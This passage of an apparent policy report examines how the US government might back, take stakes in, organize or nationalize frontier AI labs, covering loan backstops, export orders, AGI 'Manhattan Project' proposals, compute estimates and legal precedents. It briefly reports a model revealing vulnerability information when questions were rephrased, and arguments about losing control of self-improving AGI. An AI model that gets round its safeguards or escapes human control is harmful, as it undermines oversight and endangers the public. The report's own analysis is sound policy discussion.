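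Neither plan seems to have advanced since the summer. Axios called the OpenAI talks "very preliminary" in July and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Neither side has since announced an agreement. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so it has time to negotiate a government stake before it lists. Sanders's bill has not come to a vote. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

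### The backstop that OpenAI said it didn't want

A government can help a lab borrow without buying anything. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking for banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She said a government "backstop" would make the loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against the same equipment.

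AI chips are risky collateral because they lose value fast. If OpenAI stopped paying, a bank would own aging processors that other lenders might be trying to sell at the same time. Banks therefore lend only part of the chips' price and charge higher interest to cover the risk. A federal guarantee that lowered the interest rate by two percentage points would save OpenAI $4 billion a year on $200 billion of debt, but the bigger benefit would be that OpenAI could borrow more.

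Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted that "there will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he said the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

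Sacks's answer is a good guide to how a lab should value an unwritten government guarantee. As long as several labs are close to the frontier, the government can let any one of them go bankrupt and buy from the others, just as the Pentagon turned to other labs after it dropped Anthropic. A guarantee would become more likely if one lab pulled far ahead, or if so many banks held AI debt that a single failure threatened the rest.

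US law also requires agencies to estimate the lifetime cost of a formal loan guarantee and to have Congress fund that cost in advance. For a borrower with OpenAI's losses, the estimate would be high. The government finds it easier to lend to industries that support AI. Two weeks after Sacks's post, the Department of Energy lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft will buy the electricity.

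Under Altman's plan and the voluntary version that Trump described, the government would get its shares for free, so no money would reach the company and the state would lose little if the lab failed. Some critics of the 2026 proposals suspect that a government stake is a disguised backstop. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", which would be a fair description if the government paid for the shares.

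The critics may still be right about the longer term. Officials discussed putting the shares into "Trump accounts", the government's new investment accounts for children, among other options. If millions of families saw their AI shares falling toward zero, a president would find it much harder to rule out a bailout as Sacks did in 2025.

### A shareholder that also regulates

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on June 12 that it was taking both offline for everyone. It presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of every user, including those who work for American companies. Tom's Hardware describes the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on hardware. The government lifted the order on June 30, and customers regained access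 the next day.

According to media reports, the trigger was a finding by Amazon researchers that Fable would give out information about software vulnerabilities if a user rephrased the question. Amazon took this to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models would reveal the same information without any rephrasing. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic (Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

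OpenAI had a similar problem two weeks later, when it delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Lutnick's department holds the government's Intel shares, and he was one of the officials to whom Altman had presented the 5% plan. If OpenAI had already handed over the 5%, the officials deciding when GPT-5.6 could go on sale would have been making a decision that affected the government's own investment.

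Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Quartz that a government holding shares in an AI company might be "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules", since the rules could lower the value of its shares. The direct financial incentive is small. If a delay knocked 5% off OpenAI's valuation, the government's stake would lose about $3 billion on paper, or about four hours of federal spending. The political incentive could be much larger if voters owned the shares, because an official who held back a model would visibly be costing them money.

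Amazon is said to have reported Fable to the government even though it is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Roytburg discusses two possible reasons: Amazon was genuinely alarmed, or it wanted to hurt a competitor, since it also sells its own models. Either way, a large shareholder put something else ahead of the value of its shares. A government could do the same, so Purser's fear is plausible but not certain to come true.

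A government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic could raise the value of its stake by delaying Claude. Altman's plan would partly avoid this because every leading lab would give the same proportion of its shares, but it would work only if they all took part. Tom's Hardware reported in July that none of the others had indicated that they would.

Officials can also use their power over releases to get shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. That deal makes an offer of shares from a company waiting for permission to release a model look a bit less voluntary. But the timing doesn't prove that officials forced OpenAI to offer shares, since Altman had proposed the stake more than a year before anyone delayed GPT-5.6.

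Making the shares non-voting would not remove the conflict of interest, which comes from their value. A better protection would be to give the shares to a fund whose managers don't answer to the officials who approve models. Sanders's commission would be independent, but its job would include blocking harmful decisions, so it would become a second regulator that profits from the companies it regulates.

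### Sacks's objection and the public dividend

Sacks, who had left his White House post by June, blamed the labs' chiefs for the popularity of Sanders's bill. He wrote that they had frightened people with predictions of mass job losses, and that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". He still opposed it, because he thought public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He expected a government-owned AI to rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior, and compared the outcome to China's social credit system. He particularly worried that officials would turn the AI against conservatives.

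This is a serious argument against the Sanders bill, which would give a public body votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. It is much weaker against a passive 5% stake. It also leaves out how much power the government has without owning anything. In the first half of 2026, the government banned Claude from federal offices, labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forced two models offline. Laws and licenses would give a state more control over what an AI tells people than a small shareholding would.

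Supporters reply that the public deserves part of the wealth. Trump expected Americans to like AI better if they shared in its success. Sanders argues that if the companies grow as fast as many analysts expect, the fund's value and the public's benefits will grow too. Anthropic has supported the related idea of investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

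Much depends on the size of the stake and where the cash comes from. At OpenAI's current valuation, 5% of the company is worth about $180 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, as Sanders's would, each person would get about $9 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic at its IPO price would raise the payment to about $20, which would persuade few people to forgive an AI company for the loss of their job.

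Sanders's $1,000 payment is large enough to matter to a household, but the fund would need cash to make it. Half of Anthropic was worth $750 billion at the IPO price, and a 5% payment on that would be $37.5 billion a year, more than half of the company's current sales. Anthropic could not pay such a dividend while meeting its computing commitments, so the fund would have to sell shares every year, probably pushing down the price of its remaining holdings. Alaska's fund could start paying dividends because the state had oil revenue.

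Some critics would tax the companies instead. Axios mentions proposals to collect a share of pre-tax income or to tax every token a model produces. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, which is a bigger claim on a profitable lab than 5% of its shares, and it applies to every company. But a lab with no profits pays little or no income tax, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion last quarter. A token tax would raise money from OpenAI right away, but that money would have to come from its customers or from investors such as MGX.

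## Proposals for a government-run project to build AGI

A lab still has to find customers if a government buys its shares or guarantees its debts. Since 2024, several writers and one government commission have suggested that the United States go further and organize AGI development itself. They usually compare this to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. If the state became the main buyer of a lab's research, its payments might replace commercial revenue, at least for some years. The proposals differ on how much of the cost the state would pay.

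### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a government-run AGI project in June 2024 with *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presented it more as a forecast than a recommendation. He expected the US government to become seriously alarmed about AI around 2026 or 2027 and to start some kind of AGI project between late 2026 and 2028.

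Aschenbrenner wrote that Congress would appropriate "trillions for chips and power" and that the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). One trillion dollars would cover Anthropic's costs for about 14 years at the current rate. He does not say how the companies would divide the money, but he suggests that defense contracts would set up a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He compares the relationship to the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

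In return, the state would require a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and work in rooms built to keep classified conversations from leaking. They would also have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centers, enforce safety rules and keep the military uses for itself. Companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Until then, the state would presumably replace many of their customers.

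Aschenbrenner thinks a government-run project is necessary mainly because of the risk of theft. He doubts that any private company could stop China from stealing its model weights if China made that its top intelligence priority. He also objects to a chief executive having sole command of what he expects to be a decisive weapon, and he doubts that competing companies would slow down when safety tests gave worrying results.

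Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb suggests that the money could come late. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the official committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. The full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner also recalls March 2020, when Congress took only weeks to approve pandemic spending worth more than 10% of GDP. If AI funding followed the same pattern, a lab would get very little for years and then more than it could easily spend. In the meantime, it could not sign a ten-year computing contract based on the hope of later funding.

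### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The top recommendation in its annual report of November 19, 2024 (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Multiyear funding would suit a lab with long computing leases much better than the usual yearly appropriations. The commission did not name an amount. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

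The commission also asked for AI equipment to receive a "DX rating", the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. The policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the government would get priority for every chip Nvidia sells and for computing in existing data centers, although it could not seize anybody's property.

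A DX rating gives a lab no money for chips, but in a shortage it could be worth more than cash to a lab inside the program. A lab outside the program would have its orders delayed, so it might feel it had little choice but to join.

### A project that investors would still fund

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, tried to work out how such a project would operate. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, from lab researchers to former special forces operators.

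They don't expect the government to pay for everything. The big cloud companies were due to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending, and they think a secure project would cost significantly more than that each year. They believe Congress would approve that much only after AI had done something obviously comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, and that by then it would be too late to build the project with reasonable security.

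One proposal would give private investors a reason to stay. If the project produced a model that it could sell safely, the profits would go to the original investors, perhaps in proportion to each lab's value when the labs merged. Investors might also get tax breaks. The state would pay directly for security, oversight, and research on keeping powerful AI under control, all of which the market neglects. Congress would provide this funding as "no-year" money, which an agency can carry over from one year to the next.

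Under this plan, state money would supplement a lab's commercial income. The government would mostly pay for things that no customer buys, so the plan would cost taxpayers less but would not help a lab that had lost its customers.

The security demands are the strictest of the three proposals. One former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center. The facility's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. According to Harris and Harris, several teams have studied whether existing data centers could meet the necessary standard and tentatively concluded that they could not. The project would need workers with security clearances, parts made outside China and new sites far from cities.

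If those teams are right, joining would be expensive even for a lab the state paid generously. The project probably couldn't use most of the computing capacity Anthropic has already contracted for, and Anthropic would still owe the money. The teams also regard the many Chinese nationals at American labs as a security risk, so labs would presumably lose some of their researchers to vetting.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What labs would have to accept |
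|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Congress, with trillions of dollars | Merged teams, a secure site, vetting and monitoring, military uses reserved for the state |
| USCC, 2024 | Congress, through multiyear contracts of unstated size | Details left to the executive branch |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Investors for capabilities, the state for security, control and oversight | New data centers, cleared staff, federal supervision, close work with intelligence agencies |

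Harris and Harris would put the Department of Energy in charge, partly because it has run supercomputers and guarded nuclear secrets. Most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the government's role to supervision.

### How the Manhattan Project and Apollo paid companies

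Kuiken defended his proposal by saying that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry". He is largely right, but those contracts worked very differently from the way an AI lab earns revenue.

The Army spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, most of it on plants to make uranium and plutonium. The government owned the plants and hired companies to run them. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State. Union Carbide and a Kodak subsidiary ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The Department of Energy still uses this arrangement, known as "government-owned, contractor-operated", for nearly all its national laboratories.

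Under a cost-plus contract, the company does the work and bills the government. Auditors check which costs the contract allows, and the government pays those plus a fee. If the fee is fixed, the company earns the same profit however much it spends, so it has no reason to pad its costs but little reason to cut them. DuPont asked for a fee of one dollar because it did not want people to think it was profiting from the war.

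A cost-plus contract to build AGI would suit a lab in one respect, because nobody can predict what the work will cost and the government would bear that risk. Under the Pentagon's fixed-amount awards of 2025, the labs bear it.

Shareholders would like it much less. US law caps the fixed fee on research work at 15% of the estimated cost. If the government reimbursed everything Anthropic now spends, about $70 billion a year, the fee could be at most $10.5 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued the company in November. They accepted that valuation for a chance at enormous profits, which a defense contractor doesn't get.

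The government would probably also own the chips. A lab would then avoid the debts and leases that worry its investors, but it would have no machines of its own when the contract ended.

NASA spent most of its Apollo money on contractors. North American Aviation built the command module, Grumman built the lunar lander, and Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket in a NASA-owned factory in New Orleans. At first, NASA mostly used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. In the mid-1960s it moved toward incentive fees, which paid more to companies that met targets for cost, schedule and performance. A similar contract with an AI lab could tie part of the fee to a model's test results.

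Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo paid its contractors at the peak rate for long. DuPont left Hanford in 1946. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing, and in 1970 the agency canceled the last three planned landings. Boeing could go back to selling airliners, but an AI lab that had spent five years in a secret facility might find that its customers had become used to a competitor's models.

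### What Apollo-scale spending would buy

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a US national project with this much funding could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be roughly 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

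They assume that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years and that 80% of it goes to hardware. That is about 0.8% of today's GDP, the share that NASA's budget reached at the peak of Apollo. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4%, which would be $122 billion a year today.

A dollar then bought about 22 billion operations per second on Nvidia's H100 chip, and they expect that figure to improve by 30% a year. The three years of purchases therefore count as 1, 1.3 and 1.69, for a total of 3.99:

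0.8 × $244 billion × 3.99 × 22 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second

An H100 performs about 10^15 such operations a second, so this is the equivalent of roughly 17 million H100s. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips reach only 40% of their top speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other, but training with less precise numbers doubles the rate:

1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

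Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so this run would be about 5,700 times as large. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the run would be about 2,800 times as large as GPT-4's.

The widely quoted figure of 27 million GPUs comes from another calculation, based on chip supply rather than Apollo's budget. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to US buyers, added the chips already installed, and assumed that a single project got nearly all of them. They estimated that it could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations over 100 days. On the first calculation's assumptions about speed, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.9 × 10^29, close to the headline figure. The multiple of 10,000 is therefore reasonable for a project that takes over most of the country's AI chips, but a little high for one that only spends as much as Apollo.

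The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The paper projects that the government would get this power by speeding up gas plants already planned for 2027 and using emergency powers to get priority for equipment. The 7.4-gigawatt figure assumes that the chips draw 40% of their rated power. Chips in a training run usually draw much more, so the real requirement could be nearly twice as high.

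Berg and Ho acknowledge other weaknesses. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. Buying on this scale would also push up prices. And before a lab can do a run 500 times larger than its last one, it has to test its methods at intermediate sizes, which takes time whatever the budget.

### What companies have spent since

Private companies already spend at the levels that made these proposals sound extravagant. Cloud companies were due to invest $300 billion in 2025, more than Apollo's share of GDP would come to today, although not all of it was for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together now spend about $38 billion a quarter, or $154 billion a year, which is more than the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to today.

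Aschenbrenner estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* noted that this roughly matched the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture. Epoch's higher figure for Apollo, 0.8%, covers all of NASA's spending, including work unrelated to the moon.

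Chip production has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. At 2 million a quarter, Broadcom alone would deliver 27 million in a little over three years.

These chips belong to many companies, however, which use them to serve customers as well as to train models. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's computing would alone give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. The government would therefore contribute mainly the power to combine the companies' machines, more than the money to buy new ones. To fund the labs as well, it would have to replace the revenue those machines earn.

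One year of Apollo-scale spending would pay for the leading AI supercomputer projected for June 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts that machine's hardware cost at $200 billion if the trend holds, compared with about $7 billion for xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025.

### Racing and sabotage

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of powerful AI, responded the day after the commission published its report. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) calls an AGI race "a suicide race". He argues that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very fast, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. In a race, he says, no country would stop to solve that problem. He wants the United States to build "Tool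 AI", systems that strengthen industry, science and defense without replacing human judgment.

Tegmark also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. That seems too strong, since the recommendation doesn't discuss control at all, though that omission is a flaw in itself.

When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" but that he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. This reply is fair if China is about to build AGI anyway, but it doesn't address Tegmark's view that whoever builds AGI will lose control of it.

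Aschenbrenner argues that merging the American labs would end the race among them, so the project could use part of its lead to delay a training run and check its safety. But he also imagines officials weighing a three-month delay against intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. In that situation, a merged project would be under at least as much pressure as competing companies are now. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for AGI development under direct US government control.

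Other critics worry about how rival countries would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed an AGI Manhattan Project. They argue that a country would see a rival's approach to superintelligence as a threat to its survival and try to stop it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centers. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their view, an openly declared national project would give China a reason to attack, and its huge data centers would be hard to hide.

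Harris and Harris acknowledge a risk of escalation but say it already exists. They argue that a private lab close to superintelligence would also alarm China and would have worse security. They expect China to steal the lab's model and sabotage its training at the last moment.

The proposal is probably right that private ownership wouldn't protect a lab for long. But its project would include offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from the start, which seems likely to bring retaliation sooner. It recommends remote sites partly because fewer bystanders would be hurt in an attack. Few commercial customers ask a supplier to accept that risk, and a lab would want the state to pay for it.

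### The missing argument and the Apollo alternative

Ball mainly complained that the commission never argued for its recommendation. As far as he could tell, the words "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared only in the recommendation itself, in a report of nearly 800 pages. He suspected that some of the commissioners had added it to test the public's reaction.

He then listed questions that the commission had not asked. Is AGI more like a bomb or like electricity, which armies need but nobody would develop in a secret desert laboratory? If the labs merged, who would choose between their technical approaches? Could their foreign employees stay? Would the military ever release the result to the public? For a lab, the last question matters most, because it determines whether the lab would have anything to sell.

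Ball also doubted that anyone needed $100 billion data centers and expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. Models have improved much faster than he expected. His doubt about the data centers has held up better, since recent frontier models have used less training compute than outsiders assumed.

Kuiken's defense was that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and not wait for intelligence agencies to report that the country had fallen behind. That is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it would justify almost any program and doesn't help Congress choose between spending $1 billion and $1 trillion.

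Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept that a large national program might be worthwhile. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that it should be public and civilian, like Apollo. They say secrecy would make Americans distrust AI, just as the link with weapons made them distrust nuclear power. They also think the United States might lose a contest to build the biggest infrastructure, because China is very good at that.

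Their program would spread AI through schools, small businesses, health care and government. It would also pay for safety research, new energy supplies, a national data infrastructure, and technical approaches that companies neglect.

This plan would do more for the country than for frontier labs' finances. The labs would gain from cheaper electricity, and some of the new users would become customers, but much of the money would go to schools, power plants and researchers working on alternatives to the labs' own methods. Apollo is also an odd symbol for a plan to avoid a race, because the United States went to the moon to beat the Soviet Union.

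### What Washington did next

Congress has not created the program that the commission asked for. The commission also seems to have stopped pursuing the proposal, although two defenders of the idea, Randall Schriver and Kuiken, are now its chair and vice chair.

The public recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) include a national quantum computing goal and a government-owned, contractor-operated drone factory, but no AGI program. One recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so outsiders can't rule out that it concerns AGI. A commission working paper from March 2026, *Two Loops*, still uses the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on China's open models and industrial data.

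The commission published its latest report on November 18, 2026, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes its 30 recommendations without mentioning an AGI project. The commission wants independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this certification is partly meant to help American buyers get chips first, but the labs would still have to pay for them.

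The Department of Energy has adopted the Manhattan Project comparison, most visibly in the Genesis Mission, which mostly pays scientists rather than AI labs.

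## Nationalizing the AI companies

Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to join a government project more or less willingly. If they refused, the government could try to take them over. In June 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said he had been warning other business leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman has also considered the possibility, but according to Futurism, he said "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

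When a state buys an AI company, the money goes to the shareholders. The lab receives none of it and still has to pay for chips and salaries. A government could therefore spend more on a takeover than on anything else in AI without funding any training runs.

### Four kinds of takeover

People use the word "nationalization" for at least four arrangements.

| Kind | Who owns the lab afterward | What the state pays |
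|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The state | A price the owners accept |
| Compulsory taking | The state | Market value, which a court sets if the parties disagree |
| Temporary wartime control | The same shareholders | Something like rent, plus compensation for damage |
| Control through regulation | The same shareholders | Nothing, or the normal price of what it orders |

A purchase needs the owners' consent. Anthropic's founders could probably use their voting majority to reject a price that every other shareholder liked. In a compulsory taking, the owners can dispute only the compensation. Under temporary control, officials run the company, usually during a war, and then hand it back.

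A government can control AI companies through regulation without taking them over. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the US government will gradually increase its control over the labs as its security worries grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. The June export order on Claude fits this prediction fairly well, since the government owned no shares in Anthropic.

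*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a stronger version, in which the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supplies, to direct so much computing to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Private labs would keep their owners and customers but could not build their next product.

### What US law allows

The safest legal route is an act of Congress. Congress could take a lab's shares, or only its data centers and model weights. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property under this rule, so model weights and training methods would probably count too.

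A president who tried to nationalize the AI companies without Congress would have to overcome the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the power to do so. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson added that this authority is weakest when the president goes against the will of Congress, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

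At the time, the Defense Production Act did let the government requisition property, though the government's lawyers thought the procedure too slow for the steel crisis. Congress let that part of the Act lapse in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The Act's two main remaining powers are in Titles I and III, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and require companies to accept them. Title III authorizes loans, guarantees and purchases for companies that expand defense production.

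The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government can certainly use Title I to make a lab fill government orders first, if they are for a product the lab already sells. Forcing the lab to sign a new contract is mostly untested, because presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War. Forcing it to retrain a model would be harder still, because the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. None of these measures would transfer ownership of the lab to the government.

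Title III could bring a lab substantial funding, but not on the scale of a purchase. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programs in 2027, more than half of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. The entire sum would cover Anthropic's costs for about five months.

A section of the Selective Service law, which also governs the military draft, still lets the president take over a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses a priority order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and no president has tried to use it on a software company.

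The Defense Production Act may not last in its present form. Most of it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted an extension as part of a stopgap funding law. President Trump signed that law in early September, and it funds agencies until December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The extension probably ends on the same day. A House committee has also voted 41–0 for a bill that would let the president use Title I only in a declared emergency.

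### How Washington took over the railroads

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists a review of past nationalizations among its open questions. The American railroads in the First World War are a good first case because the government took over a whole industry and later gave it back.

By December 1917, loaded freight cars were stuck for miles around the eastern ports, and the competing railroads were bad at sharing cars and track. A 1916 army spending law let the president take over transport in wartime, which gave Woodrow Wilson the authority that Truman later lacked. Wilson took control of the railroads at the end of the month. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the lines as a single system, pooled their freight cars and cut duplicate passenger trains.

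Railroad shareholders kept their shares, and in March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, about $900 million a year for the industry. Shippers and passengers still paid to use the railroads. McAdoo raised wages and also raised freight rates by about a quarter, but the income did not cover the costs and the rent.

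McAdoo asked Congress to continue federal control for five more years, and the unions wanted the government to buy the railroads. Congress refused both and returned the lines to their private owners on March 1, 1920. The government had lost about $1.1 billion in 26 months. It then guaranteed the companies' income for another six months, which cost roughly half a billion more. Together these costs were about 2% of a year's GDP, and the same share today would be around $600 billion.

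The same rent formula would not work for an AI lab. Anthropic has had hardly any profitable quarters, so a rent based on past income would give almost nothing to the shareholders of one of the world's most valuable companies. They would sue and have a good case. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the Army had to pay an Omaha laundry for the customers it lost while the Army used its plant during the Second World War. A government that took over Anthropic for three years of military work could owe its shareholders for much of the commercial business the takeover had driven away.

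### The price

At their private valuations of spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would together have cost about $1.8 trillion. Since then the price has nearly doubled.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026, private rounds | $965 billion | $852 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| November 2026, IPO price and OpenAI's current round | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $2.75 trillion |
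| December 3, 2026 | almost $2.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

The December figure for Anthropic comes from ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), a French stock market report. Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gives only $1.57 trillion at almost the same share price, apparently because Yicai, a Chinese business site, leaves out some classes of shares, which a buyer would also have to pay for.

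A voluntary sale would cost more, since buyers of listed companies usually pay well above the market price to persuade the owners to sell. But the state would also get Anthropic's cash, worth about a tenth of the company's price.

None of this includes Google DeepMind or xAI, which a state could not buy on the stock market because they belong to larger companies. The state would have to buy the parent company or get Congress to separate the lab from it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

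The government would presumably borrow the money. At an interest rate of 4.5%, borrowing $3.4 trillion would cost about $150 billion a year, roughly the current total spending of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. For the same yearly sum, the state could cover all of both labs' expenses without buying their shares.

### If the state has pushed the price down

A government could try to lower the price of nationalizing AI companies by first reducing their value. Suppose bans, export orders and threats halved the two labs' combined value from $3.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion. The state would save $1.7 trillion if a court accepted the lower price.

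The court might well refuse. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that compensation should not be reduced for any fall in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property. Losses from ordinary, lawful regulation usually do reduce it. The lawsuit would therefore depend on why the government had acted, and Judge Lin and the appeals court already disagree about that in Anthropic's case.

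Both sides would also have reason to dispute the valuation date. Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). With about 18 billion shares, that is a difference of about $500 billion. Such disputes can also take years in court. The government took over the bankrupt Penn Central's rail lines in 1976 and settled the price, $2.1 billion, about five years later.

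So far, government pressure has not made Anthropic cheaper to buy. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, just before the government banned its products, and at almost six times as much in December.

A lab that failed on its own would be much cheaper to nationalize. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the government put in about $50 billion and received 61% of the new company. It had sold all its shares by the end of 2013, losing more than $10 billion overall. Bankruptcy would also let a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments drop the contracts it couldn't afford, leaving the cloud companies to bear much of the loss.

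### The case for public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He points out that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, yet Anthropic keeps building it. Ackerman also attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. He treats that threshold as permission to harm fewer, which seems unfair, because a rule about blocking releases would not make smaller disasters legal.

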